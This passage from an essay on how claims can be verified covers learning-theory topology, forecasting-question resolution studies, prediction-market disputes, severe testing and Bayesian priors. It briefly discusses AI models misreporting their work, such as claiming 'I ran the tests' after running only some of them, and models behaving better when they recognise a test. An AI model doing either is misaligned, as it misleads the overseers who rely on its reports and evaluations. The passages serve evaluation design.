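and the same holds with "<" throughout. So if X changes the probability of Y, then Y changes the probability of X, and this is just what it means for Y to confirm or disconfirm X.

Suppose a tester thinks B and C are equally likely, and that a run of 1,000 files has a 20% chance of producing a crash if B is true. The probability of a run without crashes is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Learning that C is true would raise that probability to 1, so C is meaningful to this tester. A run without crashes would also raise the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

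The proof is short and hard to fault, but it establishes less than the positivists wanted, as Leitgeb acknowledges. It concerns the effect of a sentence in communication and leaves open whether the sentence could be true. Whether a sentence passes the criterion also depends on whose probabilities one uses. F. H. Bradley, a British philosopher of the time, wrote that the Absolute enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them. No observation would have changed how probable the positivists thought this, but some might have changed the minds of Bradley's followers at Oxford. Leitgeb doubts that the criterion alone could mark off respectable science.

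The criterion is also too coarse for planning an evaluation. B, C and D all pass because test results bear on each of them, even though testing could settle B but never C. The older distinctions separate these cases, so they are still useful for sorting claims, although they failed as a test of meaning.

### An endless series of tests

*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) makes these distinctions exact, using results from formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which questions a method of inquiry can answer. To apply this to version 3.2, a tester lists all the valid files, shortest first, and opens them in order, writing 0 if the program handles the file and 1 if it crashes. This assumes that the program always does one or the other, and that it does the same every time with the same file.

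A world is one complete way things might turn out, which here is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A claim is the set of worlds in which it is true. B is the set of all sequences that contain a 1, and C contains only the sequence 000…. An information state is the set of worlds that the evidence so far leaves open. After three files without a crash, it contains every sequence that begins with 000.

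A method is a rule that takes an information state and returns a claim to believe. A method with nothing to report can return the trivial claim that one of the possible worlds is the actual one. Genin and Kelly call a claim verifiable if some method never returns a falsehood and ends up believing the claim for good exactly when the claim is true. They prove that a claim is verifiable exactly when it is an open set.

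The term "open" comes from topology, a branch of mathematics. A claim about endless sequences is open if every sequence that makes it true has some finite beginning that already guarantees it. B is open, because nothing that follows 0, 0, 1 can make it false. C is not open, because any number of 0s could be followed by a 1.

The proof starts with open claims. If a claim is open, the tester can stay silent until the results guarantee it and then assert it. This method never errs, and if the claim is true, the results eventually guarantee it. If a claim is not open, it is true in some world where no finite run of initial results guarantees it. A method that asserts the claim at some point in that world would also assert it in another world where the results up to then are the same but the claim is false, so the method can err. A method that never asserts the claim in the first world misses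 a truth.

A claim is refutable if its negation is verifiable, and decidable if it is both. C is refutable, since its negation is B. "None of the first thousand files makes it crash" is decidable, since a thousand results determine whether it is true. Genin and Kelly give the example of someone watching an unknown program run. The claim that it will eventually halt is verifiable, because the watcher will see it halt if it does. The claim that it will never halt is refutable but not verifiable, because a program that has run for a year may still halt tomorrow.

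None of this sets a time limit. B is verifiable even if the only file that causes a crash is the ten-billionth on the list, though an evaluator with only a week may well not find it.

A claim's place also depends on what the evaluator takes for granted and what evidence is available. The set of worlds includes only the possibilities that the evaluator takes seriously. If the tester knew that version 3.2 ignored everything after the first 100 bytes of a file, only finitely many cases would differ, and C would become decidable. A proof about the program's code would likewise rule out every sequence containing a 1.

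### Right in the end, without knowing it

If a method must never err, no one can conclude from tests that C is true. Genin and Kelly therefore define a weaker standard. A claim is verifiable in the limit when some method leads its user to eventually accept the claim for good if and only if it is true, even if the user makes mistakes along the way.

C meets this standard. The tester believes C from the start and rejects it at the first crash, so the tester's final opinion is correct whether C is true or false. But the tester can never know that an opinion in favour of C is final, so verifiability in the limit is no basis for marking C correct on a particular day.

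More complicated claims also qualify. When the test results are endless, a claim is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is equivalent to a list of refutable claims joined by "or". The list may be endless, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The tester works through the list in order, keeping each claim until the evidence refutes it and then moving to the next one not yet refuted.

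### Rates and random samples

D needs separate treatment because it is about a rate. Suppose the evaluator has decided which files count and how to draw them at random, so that each draw is independent and has the same chance of producing a crash. If three of 10,000 sampled files cause a crash, the true rate could still be one half, although such a sample would then be extremely unlikely. The sample rules out only rates of 0 and 1, so the evaluator cannot assert D by any method without some risk of error.

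Genin and Kelly replace the ban on error with a limit on its probability. A claim is statistically verifiable if, for any limit above zero, there is a method whose chance of asserting the claim stays within that limit when the claim is false and approaches 1 as the sample grows when the claim is true. They prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, the statistically verifiable claims are again exactly the open sets, in the weak topology.

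A claim about a single rate is "open" here if, whenever it is true, it would still be true if the rate were slightly higher or lower. If the rate is 0.8 in 1,000, for example, slightly higher and lower rates are also below 1 in 1,000, and the same holds for any rate below that line. "The rate is below 1 in 1,000" is therefore open, which makes it statistically verifiable. "The rate is exactly 1 in 1,000" is not open, because a rate of 1.0001 in 1,000 makes it false, and a sample of any given size may fail to tell the two rates apart. This claim is only refutable, because if the rate is something else, a large enough sample will probably reveal the difference. Genin and Kelly make the same point about a coin, for which "the chance of heads is exactly 0.5" is refutable but not verifiable.

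Their proof supplies a working method. Applied to D, it asserts the claim once the share of files that open normally is at least 0.999 plus a safety margin t. For n files and a limit α on the chance of error, the margin is

t = √( ln(π²n² / 6α) / 2n )

The margin shrinks towards zero as n grows, so if D is true, the observed share will eventually clear it. But it shrinks slowly enough that, if D is false, the chance of wrongly asserting D after n files is at most 6α/(π²n²). These bounds add up to α over all values of n, so a tester can check after every file and still keep the total risk within the limit. The proof requires only that some method works, and an evaluator would choose one that needs fewer files.

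The negation of D, that the rate is 1 in 1,000 or more, is not statistically verifiable, but only because the rate could be exactly 1 in 1,000. If the rate is higher than that, a large enough sample can show that D is false with as small a risk of error as the evaluator likes.

D also supports C less than one might expect. Even a crash rate of zero among the files the evaluator might draw would not establish C if some valid files had no chance of being drawn.

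### The ladder of quantifiers

"Some" and "all" are quantifiers, words that specify how many cases a claim covers. Logicians sort claims into levels, called the arithmetical hierarchy, by how many times "some" and "all" alternate when each ranges over an infinite collection. B, with one "some", and C, with one "all", are at the lowest level. Each further alternation moves a claim up one level.

If a publisher goes on issuing releases of a program forever, no finite amount of testing can verify or refute the claim "From some release on, no file makes the program crash". This is a some-all claim, meaning that there is some release such that, for all releases from then on and all files, no crash occurs. Testing can't verify it because a crash may always come later, and can't refute it because the crash-free period may still begin after any crash observed so far.

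The claim is verifiable in the limit, however. The tester works through all combinations of release and file, and after each test picks the earliest release such that neither it nor any later release has a known crash. The tester answers "no" to the whole claim whenever a new crash forces a later choice, and "yes" otherwise. If the claim is true, the choice eventually stops changing and the answer stays "yes". If it is false, new crashes keep forcing later choices, so the tester never stops returning to "no".

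Reversing the order gives the all-some claim "After every release there will be a later one that some file crashes." This negates the some-all claim, and it is not even verifiable in the limit, because an opponent who controls the results can defeat any method. The opponent supplies results without crashes until the method stops believing the claim. A sound method must eventually do so, because the claim would be false if the crash-free results continued forever. The opponent then produces a crash in a new release and goes back to results without crashes until the method stops believing again. If this repeats forever, crashes keep appearing in later releases, so the claim is true, yet the method has stopped believing it infinitely often. At most, a method can end up permanently rejecting such a claim if and only if it is false.

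The positivists' "For every question, there is an answer" has this all-some form, which is why it fits neither of their tests. A claim high on the ladder can still be meaningful, and people can still bet on it.

### Placing the assertions

Claims A to D fit the scheme almost as written, once the evaluator has chosen the files for D. Claims E and F are too vague to pick out a definite set of worlds, so where each belongs in the scheme depends on how it is made precise.

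For E, the evaluator has to name a second language and a measure of reliability, such as the average number of crashes per 1,000 hours of use. If the claim covers two published lists of programs with complete records, the evaluator can calculate both averages and compare them. If it covers all programs that anyone has written or will write in the two languages, there is no complete list, and the evaluator can only sample from a collection that stands in for them.

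E might also mean that the language itself makes programs more reliable. Records of existing programs are poor evidence for that, since more careful programmers may prefer the language. Ruling out such explanations requires a further assumption. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses the theorem about open sets to argue that assumptions strong enough to license causal conclusions cannot be verified statistically. An evaluator who reads E causally should write the assumption into the settlement condition, because the data will not confirm it.

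Suppose that in F, "better" means a higher score on a named test, and one program replaces another when it has more users. If the new program only has to overtake the old one on a single day, F is a "some" claim. If it has to stay ahead from then on, F is a "some-all" claim, and seeing it take the lead will not settle F.

| Assertion | Reading | Type | What a finite test can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
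| A | As it stands | Decidable | True or false |
| B | As it stands | Verifiable (some) | True, if a file causes a crash; otherwise no result |
| C | As it stands | Refutable (all) | False, if a file causes a crash; otherwise only support |
| D | For files drawn at random from a chosen collection | Statistically verifiable | True or false with a limited risk of error, unless the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 |
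| E | As it stands | None, too vague | Nothing |
| E | Fewer crashes on average, for two complete lists of programs | Decidable | True or false |
| E | Fewer crashes on average, for programs drawn at random from two chosen collections | Statistically verifiable | True or false with a limited risk of error, unless the averages are equal |
| F | As it stands | None, too vague | Nothing |
| F | On some day, a program with a higher score will have more users | Verifiable (some) | True, if it happens; never false |
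| F | From some day on, a program with a higher score will always have more users | Verifiable in the limit (some-all) | A provisional answer that later evidence may reverse |

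## Writing down what would settle a claim

Defining "better" and "replaces" was enough to sort F by type. To settle F, the resolver also has to know where to look, when to stop looking, and what to do if the evidence never appears. People who write forecasting questions have a procedure for this, and researchers now use language models to carry it out on thousands of questions.

### Six things to fix in advance

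Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. One asked whether US measles cases reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would reach at least 2,000 by 31 December. A full settlement condition for such a question fixes six things:

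- The quantity, here measles cases in the United States during 2025, as the CDC counts them.
- The threshold, 2,000 or more. "More than 2,000" would give a different result at exactly 2,000.
- The admissible source, the CDC's published total.
- The date, the end of 31 December 2025 in a stated time zone.
- A fallback source, such as the sum of the state health departments' figures, in case the CDC stops publishing.
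- A rule for annulment, which means declaring that the question has no valid result. The resolver might annul if neither source gives a figure within a month of the deadline.

Bosse and colleagues told the models to give each question a start date as well as an end date, since otherwise an event from last year might count. They also told them to choose a source that is certain to exist when the question is settled, such as a regular publication rather than a report that a consultancy might issue. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) also had models write questions, and told them to state that a question becomes unresolvable if the event moves past the deadline.

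Naming a single source makes a question easy to settle but ties the result to that source's mistakes. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes an example from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The bet was on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March, and the rules named one online tracker as the source. The tracker showed more than $3 billion, but according to Protos the figure was based on the department's own false claims.

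### The clairvoyance test

A claim passes the clairvoyance test if a clairvoyant who can see the whole future could say whether it comes true without first asking what it means. The test comes from decision analysis, a method of making choices under uncertainty that Ronald Howard and others developed from the 1960s. The textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (SmartOrg, 2021) places the test just before the section on assigning probabilities. This order makes sense because two people who assign 60% and 80% to a loosely worded claim may expect the same future and disagree only about what the claim means.

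Adams (2026), in *It's Not On The House*, describes a question that was too vague to settle clearly. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders did about $57 million of business on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" there. She appeared briefly in the background of the half-time show, without a microphone. Millions of people watched, yet it was still unclear who had won the bet, so even a trader who had foreseen the show would not have known which side to take.

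The test catches only vagueness. A claim that something will "eventually" happen can pass, because someone who could see the whole future could settle it, but an ordinary resolver might wait forever. The procedure therefore also calls for a date.

### Three versions of F

F says "A better program will eventually replace it", where "it" is the program as a whole. A first revision might be:

*Version 1. By the end of 2030, a program with a higher score on a reliability test will have more users.*

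The clairvoyant would ask which test this means and how to count users. The revision has already dropped "eventually", so a replacement in 2031 would now come too late to count. It has also narrowed "better", which could have meant faster, cheaper or easier to use.

*Version 2. In at least one month from January 2027 to December 2030, another program will have more downloads than this one and will open more of the 4,000 files in the publisher's test collection without crashing.*

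The claim is now about downloads rather than users, although one person may download a program ten times and a company may download it once for a thousand employees. A single good month is also enough to count as replacement, which is less than most people would mean by the word. The clairvoyant would still need to know which website's downloads count, which releases the tester should compare, and whether a copy of the program under a new name is "another program".

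*Version 3. In at least one calendar month (UTC) from January 2027 to December 2030, FileHub's monthly table will show more downloads for another program than for this one. The other program's latest release at the end of that month will also open more of the 4,000 files, as the collection stood on 1 January 2027, without crashing on the evaluator's test computer than this program's latest release. Programs from the same publisher, or built from this program's code, do not count. The resolver reads the table on 31 January 2031, or an archived copy if the table has gone, and annuls the question if months are missing and no remaining month makes the claim true.*

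FileHub is an invented download site. Once its table and the test computer are specified, the clairvoyant has no more questions to ask. But the last revision also has a drawback, because version 3 excludes replacements made by copying a program's code and improving it, which programmers often do.

### The substitution problem

Version 3 can be settled, but the model never asserted it. This is an example of the substitution problem, in which the resolver settles the rewritten claim but the original stays unsettled unless the result also applies to it.

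A test for this is whether the speaker would accept the result as bearing on what they said. An evaluator should apply it to each possible result separately. If version 3 comes out true, whoever asserted F could hardly deny that this supports it, but if version 3 comes out false, they can fairly reply "I said eventually". Version 3 could therefore justify marking F right, but not marking it wrong. If the evaluator can still question the model, it may be better to ask for a deadline and score the dated claim as a new assertion.

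Automatic question writing can make the problem worse. Bosse and colleagues told their models to try to stay faithful to the original question but to put quality first, and to be willing to change numerical thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain. The instructions also suggest replacing a broad event with a narrower one, such as asking whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours instead of whether they will go to war. "Missile" is easier to define than "war", but if troops landed and nobody fired a missile, the answer would be "no", and someone who had predicted a war would not accept it.

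This matters when an evaluator wants to grade what a model actually said. It doesn't weaken Bosse and colleagues' study, which required difficult questions but didn't require them to match the articles that inspired them.

### Questions that models write and resolve

Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 texts, most of them news articles. Models with web access proposed 14,073 rough questions and refined each one. Other models then kept only the questions they rated "great" for both quality and clarity and "very certainly" resolvable. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of those proposed.

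In January 2026 three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question. They disagreed on 131, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties. The system resolved 436 questions "yes" and 1,058 "no", and annulled 5.

An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors. The system had confused yes and no in two cases, and in the other two it had given an answer where it should have annulled. Three of the 100 should have been annulled, and the system had caught one. Data were missing for all three. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the admissible sources for the other two did not publish the required figures.

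Four errors in 100 would suggest a rate of 4%, but Bosse and colleagues report 4.9%. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the check. After k errors in n questions, the average of the updated distribution is

(k + 1) / (n + 2) = 5/102 ≈ 4.9%

The same distribution puts 95% of its weight between 1.6% and 9.8%. For the full set, that means between 24 and 147 wrong resolutions. The range is wide because 100 questions is a small sample. It also assumes that the expert made no mistakes.

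The formula gives 4/102, or 3.9%, as the share of questions that deserve annulment, with a range of 1.1% to 8.4%. Even the bottom of that range amounts to about 16 of the 1,499 questions, three times as many as the system annulled. Someone who relied on the system's own count would conclude that 99.7% of the questions could be settled, when the better estimate is 96%. Questions that should have been annulled but weren't stay in the data as false instances of "yes" or "no", and forecasters gain or lose points on them although there was no valid outcome to predict.

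On their own, the three copies of Gemini would not have annulled anything. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tends to accept the short extracts in search results without checking whether the settlement condition allows the source. The instructions may have contributed, since they called for a "yes" or "no" and mentioned annulment only in passing.

"No" is often harder to establish than "yes". One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its list under certain orders. The Gemini copies found no news of this and got the answer wrong. A lack of news is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland, because everyone would hear of an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that a government database has not changed.

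The 96% figure also comes from questions that had passed a strict filter. Even among these, outside forecasters judged 12 of 149 ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The 96% therefore gives little idea of how many sentences in an ordinary model answer could become questions this clear.

### Why similar questions get different answers

Dai and colleagues instructed their resolver to be much more cautious. Their benchmark, CruxBench, tests whether models can find "cruxes", smaller questions whose answers would change people's beliefs about a larger one. Eight models each wrote one crux for each of 293 Polymarket questions. Dai and colleagues define a crux as resolvable if a language model acting as resolver can unambiguously evaluate it as true or false at a specific time. They told the resolver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to call a crux unresolvable if any doubt remained, and it did so for 192 of the 2,344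 cruxes, or 8%. Nobody had filtered these cruxes as strictly as Bosse and colleagues filtered their questions, so the instructions explain only part of the difference.

Dai and colleagues examined 50 of the unresolvable cruxes and found three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data are unavailable or not detailed enough | 25 | Daily revenue that a live web page displays but news sources do not archive |
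| Nobody can reliably observe the event, or its absence | 16 | Whether at least two women will appear on covers of *Time* in a given period |
| The event or the data fall outside the period | 9 | A government report that comes out late |

The magazine example is decidable because the covers in any period form a short, public list. Two covers are enough to answer "yes", but answering "no" requires checking all of them. A person in a library could do that in an hour, but the resolver could only search news articles. Whether a question can be resolved therefore depends on the resolver's tools as well as on the question.

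Different models often wrote almost the same crux. Dai and colleagues scored pairs of cruxes for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Among pairs that scored at least 0.8 and had a numerical threshold in both cruxes, 84% had different thresholds and 24% received different answers. Two careful evaluators could also write versions of F that both pass the clairvoyance test but receive different answers. One safeguard is to write several versions before any evidence comes in and treat the original as settled only if they all receive the same answer.

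Small changes in wording also affect when a question settles. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two people on 25 October, and the market's probability that any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year rose from about 24% to 43%. Charges four days later barely changed it because traders had already reacted to the arrests.

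### A sale in May, announced in June

In 2026 a disagreement over dates cost some Polymarket users a lot of money. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a huge stock of bitcoin and had long refused to sell any. Polymarket offered a contract on whether it would sell any by 31 May. The deadline was 11:59 p.m. New York time that day, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June.

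Trading was still open that morning because users had disputed the proposed result. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes how Hunter Guo, a student in London, read the announcement and bought thousands of "yes" contracts. Polymarket then added a note that confirmation from outside the contract's time frame did not count. Guo lost $35,000. In all, 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on "yes".

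Guo argued that under the rule, the outcome depended on whether the company had sold bitcoin by 31 May, not on whether the sale was publicly known by then. Traders on the other side pointed out that Polymarket had refused late information in earlier disputes. They said that if new evidence could always reopen a bet, some bets might never be fully settled.

The second argument is a good reason to set a deadline for evidence, but the deadline for the event can be earlier. The contract could have covered sales up to 31 May and accepted any company filing up to 30 June. Version 3 of F separates the dates this way, with downloads counted to December 2030 and a table read a month later. Because the contract had no such gap, it resolved to "no" when the ordinary meaning of the question called for "yes", and a forecaster who had correctly expected a sale would have been scored as wrong.

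Polymarket's note also came after people had placed their bets, but a settlement condition has to exist in advance. Its competitor Kalshi also clarified a contract after people had bet on it. The contract was on who would "officially" lead Venezuela on 1 June 2026. US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro in January, and most traders backed the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez. In April Kalshi announced that Maduro would win if the contract expired that day, because state institutions still recognized him as the constitutional president. A clairvoyant would have asked before betting began whose recognition made a leader official.

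Polymarket passes disputes to holders of a digital token called UMA, whose votes count in proportion to their holdings. On the Strategy contract, they could vote "no" if the announcement date mattered, "yes" if the sale date mattered, or "too early" if the rules were too vague. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports that in nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had money on the result.

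Automated evaluations can have a milder conflict of this kind. In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro helped resolve the questions and also ranked first among the forecasters. If it misreads some kinds of evidence in both roles, some of its wrong forecasts will count as right. The expert found only two reversed answers in 100, so the effect on the ranking was probably small, but using a different resolver would have avoided the doubt.

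### Claims a model makes about itself

Models that write programs often report on their own work, for example by stating "I ran the tests." A log can settle this claim if the software that ran the tests wrote the log and the model could not alter it. But on a loose reading, the claim is true even if the model ran only three of forty tests, or ran all forty and then changed the code. The settlement condition should therefore name the tests and require a run after the last change.

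The same applies to reports of research. Bosse and colleagues told their resolver to list every search it had made, word for word, so that others could check its reasoning. A record kept by the search tool would show whether the list was complete.

Reasons are harder to check than actions. Suppose a model says, "I gave 14 May because the release page says so". A log can show that it opened the page, but the model might still have answered from memory. An evaluator can ask the question again with a copy of the page that says 21 May. If the answer changes to 21 May in 95 of 100 runs, the page probably determined the first answer too. The reruns test how the model generally behaves, so the reason for its first answer remains an inference.

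Even so, evaluators can check claims like this more easily than most claims about causes, because they can run the model again under changed conditions. "I would have given the same date in French" is a conditional claim, like the one about rewriting the program in another language, but an evaluator can check this one by asking in French. G is also a model's report about itself, but it includes a number that an evaluator can score.

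A model's claim "I find this interesting" has no agreed settlement condition. Its truth may depend on whether a model can care about anything, a question that the dispute over assertion also left unresolved. An evaluator could have the model choose between topics 100 times and count how often it picks the one it called interesting, but that would only settle a claim about the model's choices.

A person who calls chess interesting might accept the substitute, a count of how often they choose it, because never choosing it would need explaining. A model's acceptance is weaker evidence, because the model may agree to any condition the evaluator proposes. The evaluator could test this by proposing the count in some fresh conversations and an incompatible condition in others. If the model accepts both, its agreement is no reason to treat the count as settling what it said.

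## Testing claims about every case or all time

Adding a deadline made it possible to settle F, but C has no equally simple fix. Limiting C to the 4,000 files in the publisher's test collection would raise the substitution problem again. To judge C as it stands, the evaluator can search for a file that makes version 3.2 crash, open a random sample of files, combine the results with a prior probability, or look for a proof. Sampling also suits D. E needs rewriting before any of these methods apply.

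### Searching for a crash

One confirmed crash on a valid file settles C as false, so a tester should search where crashes are most likely. Programs tend to fail on cases their authors never thought of, such as an empty file or a table with a million columns. Testers also use fuzzers, programs that generate strange files by the thousand. Many of these files break the format's rules, so the tester has to check that a file is valid before counting a crash against C.

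A search that finds nothing leaves C open, but some failed searches are stronger evidence than others. According to Mayo (2004), a philosopher of science, a failed search is a good sign that an error is absent if the search would very probably have found the error if it existed. She calls such a test severe. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) adds as a minimum requirement that a claim has not passed a severe test if people did little or nothing that would have refuted it if it were false. For example, a tester might open the same file a million times without an error, but if the program always treats that file the same way, every opening after the first was bound to succeed.

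The severity of a search depends on how common crashes would be if C were false. If a share p of files cause a crash, the chance that 3,000 random files include at least one that does is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

| Share of files that cause a crash | Chance that 3,000 random files include one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

Opening 3,000 files without a crash is therefore a severe test of the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 files cause a crash. It hardly tests C, because C is also false if one file in a million causes a crash, and a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it. Opening more files would make rarer crashes detectable, but the test could still miss crashes that are even rarer.

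A directed search has a better chance of finding rare crashes, but its severity is harder to calculate. Testers can estimate it by planting faults. If they put a different fault in each of 20 copies of the program and the search exposes 18 of them, they can expect it to catch roughly nine in ten faults of that kind. It will probably catch a smaller share of the faults still in version 3.2, because the publisher's own tests have already missed those.

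A directed search also doesn't measure how often users will see a crash. If a fuzzer opens a million unusual files without a crash, that is only weak evidence about the crash rate for users' own files, because the fuzzer didn't sample from them.

### The rule of three

For D, the evaluator does need a crash rate. Suppose the chosen collection is all the valid files users uploaded to a certain website last year, and the evaluator draws n of them at random. If the true crash rate is p, each file opens normally with probability 1 − p, and all n open normally with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run without a crash is very improbable if p is large, so it is evidence against a high crash rate.

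The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. For large n, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, which makes 0.05^(1/n) about 1 − 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

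After 300 files open without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.99%, or about 1 in 100. That is ten times too high to support D, the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Supporting D takes 2,995 files without a crash, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.05. With the same 5% risk of error, the all-purpose method from Genin and Kelly's proof would require about 18.5 million.

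The 95% describes the procedure. An evaluator who follows it will assert D at most 5% of the time when D is false, which is different from D having a 95% chance of being true.

The bound also allows many crashes. When 3,000 files have been tested without a crash, it is 0.0998%, so a collection of a million files could contain 998 that crash the program, and a random sample of 3,000 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. An evaluator could correctly accept D on this evidence even if C had nearly a thousand counterexamples.

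If one file causes a crash, C is false, but D may still be true. The evaluator then needs a larger sample, because one crash in 4,742 files supports D as strongly as none in 2,995. The evaluator must not discard the first sample and start again. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, each new sample of 2,995 files has a 5% chance of producing no crashes, so someone who makes 14 attempts and reports only the best has a better than even chance of "confirming" D. According to the review of *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mayo criticizes standard statistical methods for leaving room for this kind of cherry-picking.

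Statisticians disagree about a subtler case. Two testers each open 4,742 files and see one crash, on the last file. The first planned to open exactly 4,742 files, and the second planned to stop at the first crash. If the crash rate were 1 in 1,000, the first tester would see at most one crash 5% of the time, but the second would reach the last file without an earlier crash only 0.9% of the time. By Mayo's standard, the second tester has tested D more severely.

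The likelihood principle implies that this difference is irrelevant, because evidence depends only on how probable each possible rate makes the observed results, and both testers observed the same results. Mayo (2025) describes critics who use the principle to argue that severity should play no part in inference. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by including the stopping rule in the settlement condition, so that both sides can calculate what they need.

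### When a clean sample misleads

The rule of three assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the claim is about. A tester can come close to meeting both conditions for files, but this is much harder for AI systems. Suppose a company's chatbot says "I never give out customers' phone numbers", and an evaluator sends it 3,000 requests without getting a number. Under the rule of three, this result suggests that the chatbot fails on fewer than 1 request in 1,000.

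But the evaluator may have written 30 requests and made 100 versions of each by changing the customer's name. If the name makes no difference to whether the chatbot gives in, the evaluator has in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Test sets often have this structure because varying an old question takes much less work than thinking of a new one.

The test requests may also differ from those the chatbot will get in use. Evaluators tend to write short, clear requests in one language. Somebody who wants a phone number may try 50 approaches in one conversation and, if one works, may post it where thousands of others will copy it. The failure rate would then rise even though the chatbot had not changed. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during the test than with customers.

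Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce a refusal 999 times and a phone number once. One refusal therefore doesn't show that the chatbot will always refuse that request, whereas one test is enough for a file that a program always handles in the same way.

Even with a perfect sample, the evaluator has to detect the failures. A crash is obvious, but a model grading the replies may miss a phone number written out in words. If it misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, to about 2 in 1,000 after 3,000 replies with no detected failures.

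A claim that an AI system never does something applies to future requests as well, and nobody can draw a random sample of those. The company may also replace the underlying model. Applying a test's result to later versions requires assuming that they will behave like the tested one, and the test cannot support that assumption.

For the most critical software, sampling would take too long even if all its assumptions held. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that the reliability required of such software was often near or beyond the limits of what engineers could achieve, and even more often of what they could demonstrate. The paper was prompted by a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood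 and Strigini, 2011). By the rule of three, showing this at the 95% level would take three billion hours without a failure. A single copy would have to run for about 342,000 years, and a thousand copies in parallel would have to run for about 342 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

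### What 300 clean files say about the next million

Sampling gives a bound on the crash rate but not a probability that C is true. The evaluator needs a prior for that, which is a set of probabilities assigned before the test. One option is the uniform prior that Bosse and colleagues used, under which all crash rates are equally likely.

To find the chance that the next k files will all pass after n clean ones, take the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ over all rates p and divide it by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ. The first average is 1/(n + k + 1) and the second is 1/(n + 1), so the chance is

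(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

After 300 clean files, the probability that the next one passes is 301/302, or 99.7%. The probability that the next 300 all pass is 301/601, or about a half, and for the next million it is 301/1,000,301, or 0.03%. This probability tends to zero as the number of further files grows. C requires every file to pass, so its probability under this prior is zero, and would still be zero after 300 million clean files.

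Rudolf Carnap, a logical positivist, got the same result in the systems of inductive logic he published in 1950, where a law about infinitely many cases had probability zero whatever the evidence. He accepted this, arguing that people who rely on a law need only expect it to hold in the next case. An engineer who uses the laws of physics to build a bridge, for example, only needs to expect them to hold for that bridge.

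Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, had drawn the opposite conclusion decades earlier. He and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch argued that scientists do become confident in general laws after a limited number of observations. If the uniform prior makes this impossible, the prior is wrong. A law should start with some probability above zero, which evidence can then raise.

Suppose the evaluator follows Jeffreys and gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the crash rate is exactly zero, spreading the other 0.9 evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. If the rate is zero, 300 clean files are certain. Otherwise their average probability is 1/301. The updated probability that the rate is zero is

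0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/301) ≈ 0.97

The chance that the next million files will all pass is now also about 0.97, up from 0.0003. Strictly, this supports a crash rate of zero, which would not by itself establish C.

The two priors give nearly the same probability that the next file will be clean, 99.7% and 99.99%. They differ more on long runs and on the claim about all files without limit, which the test did not cover. Both calculations use the same 300 results, so the whole difference comes from the prior. Carnap and Jeffreys disagreed about what to assume before looking, and no number of clean files would have raised Carnap's probability for that unlimited claim above zero.

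An evaluator who sides with Jeffreys should still be careful with the 0.97, because it depends mostly on how the calculation treats a faulty program, meaning one that crashes on any files. Spreading the 0.9 evenly over all crash rates implies that a faulty program probably crashes on a large share of files, and 300 clean files are strong evidence against that. But a publisher is unlikely to release a program that crashes on half its files. If the evaluator spreads the 0.9 evenly over rates from 0 to 1 in 1,000 instead, a faulty program would usually pass 300 files too, and the probability of a zero rate rises only from 0.1 to about 0.11.

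An evaluator who reports a probability for C should therefore also report the prior probability assigned to a crash rate of zero and the rates considered likely if it is not zero. A reader who sees only "97%" will probably mistake it for a test result.

### What a proof checker settles

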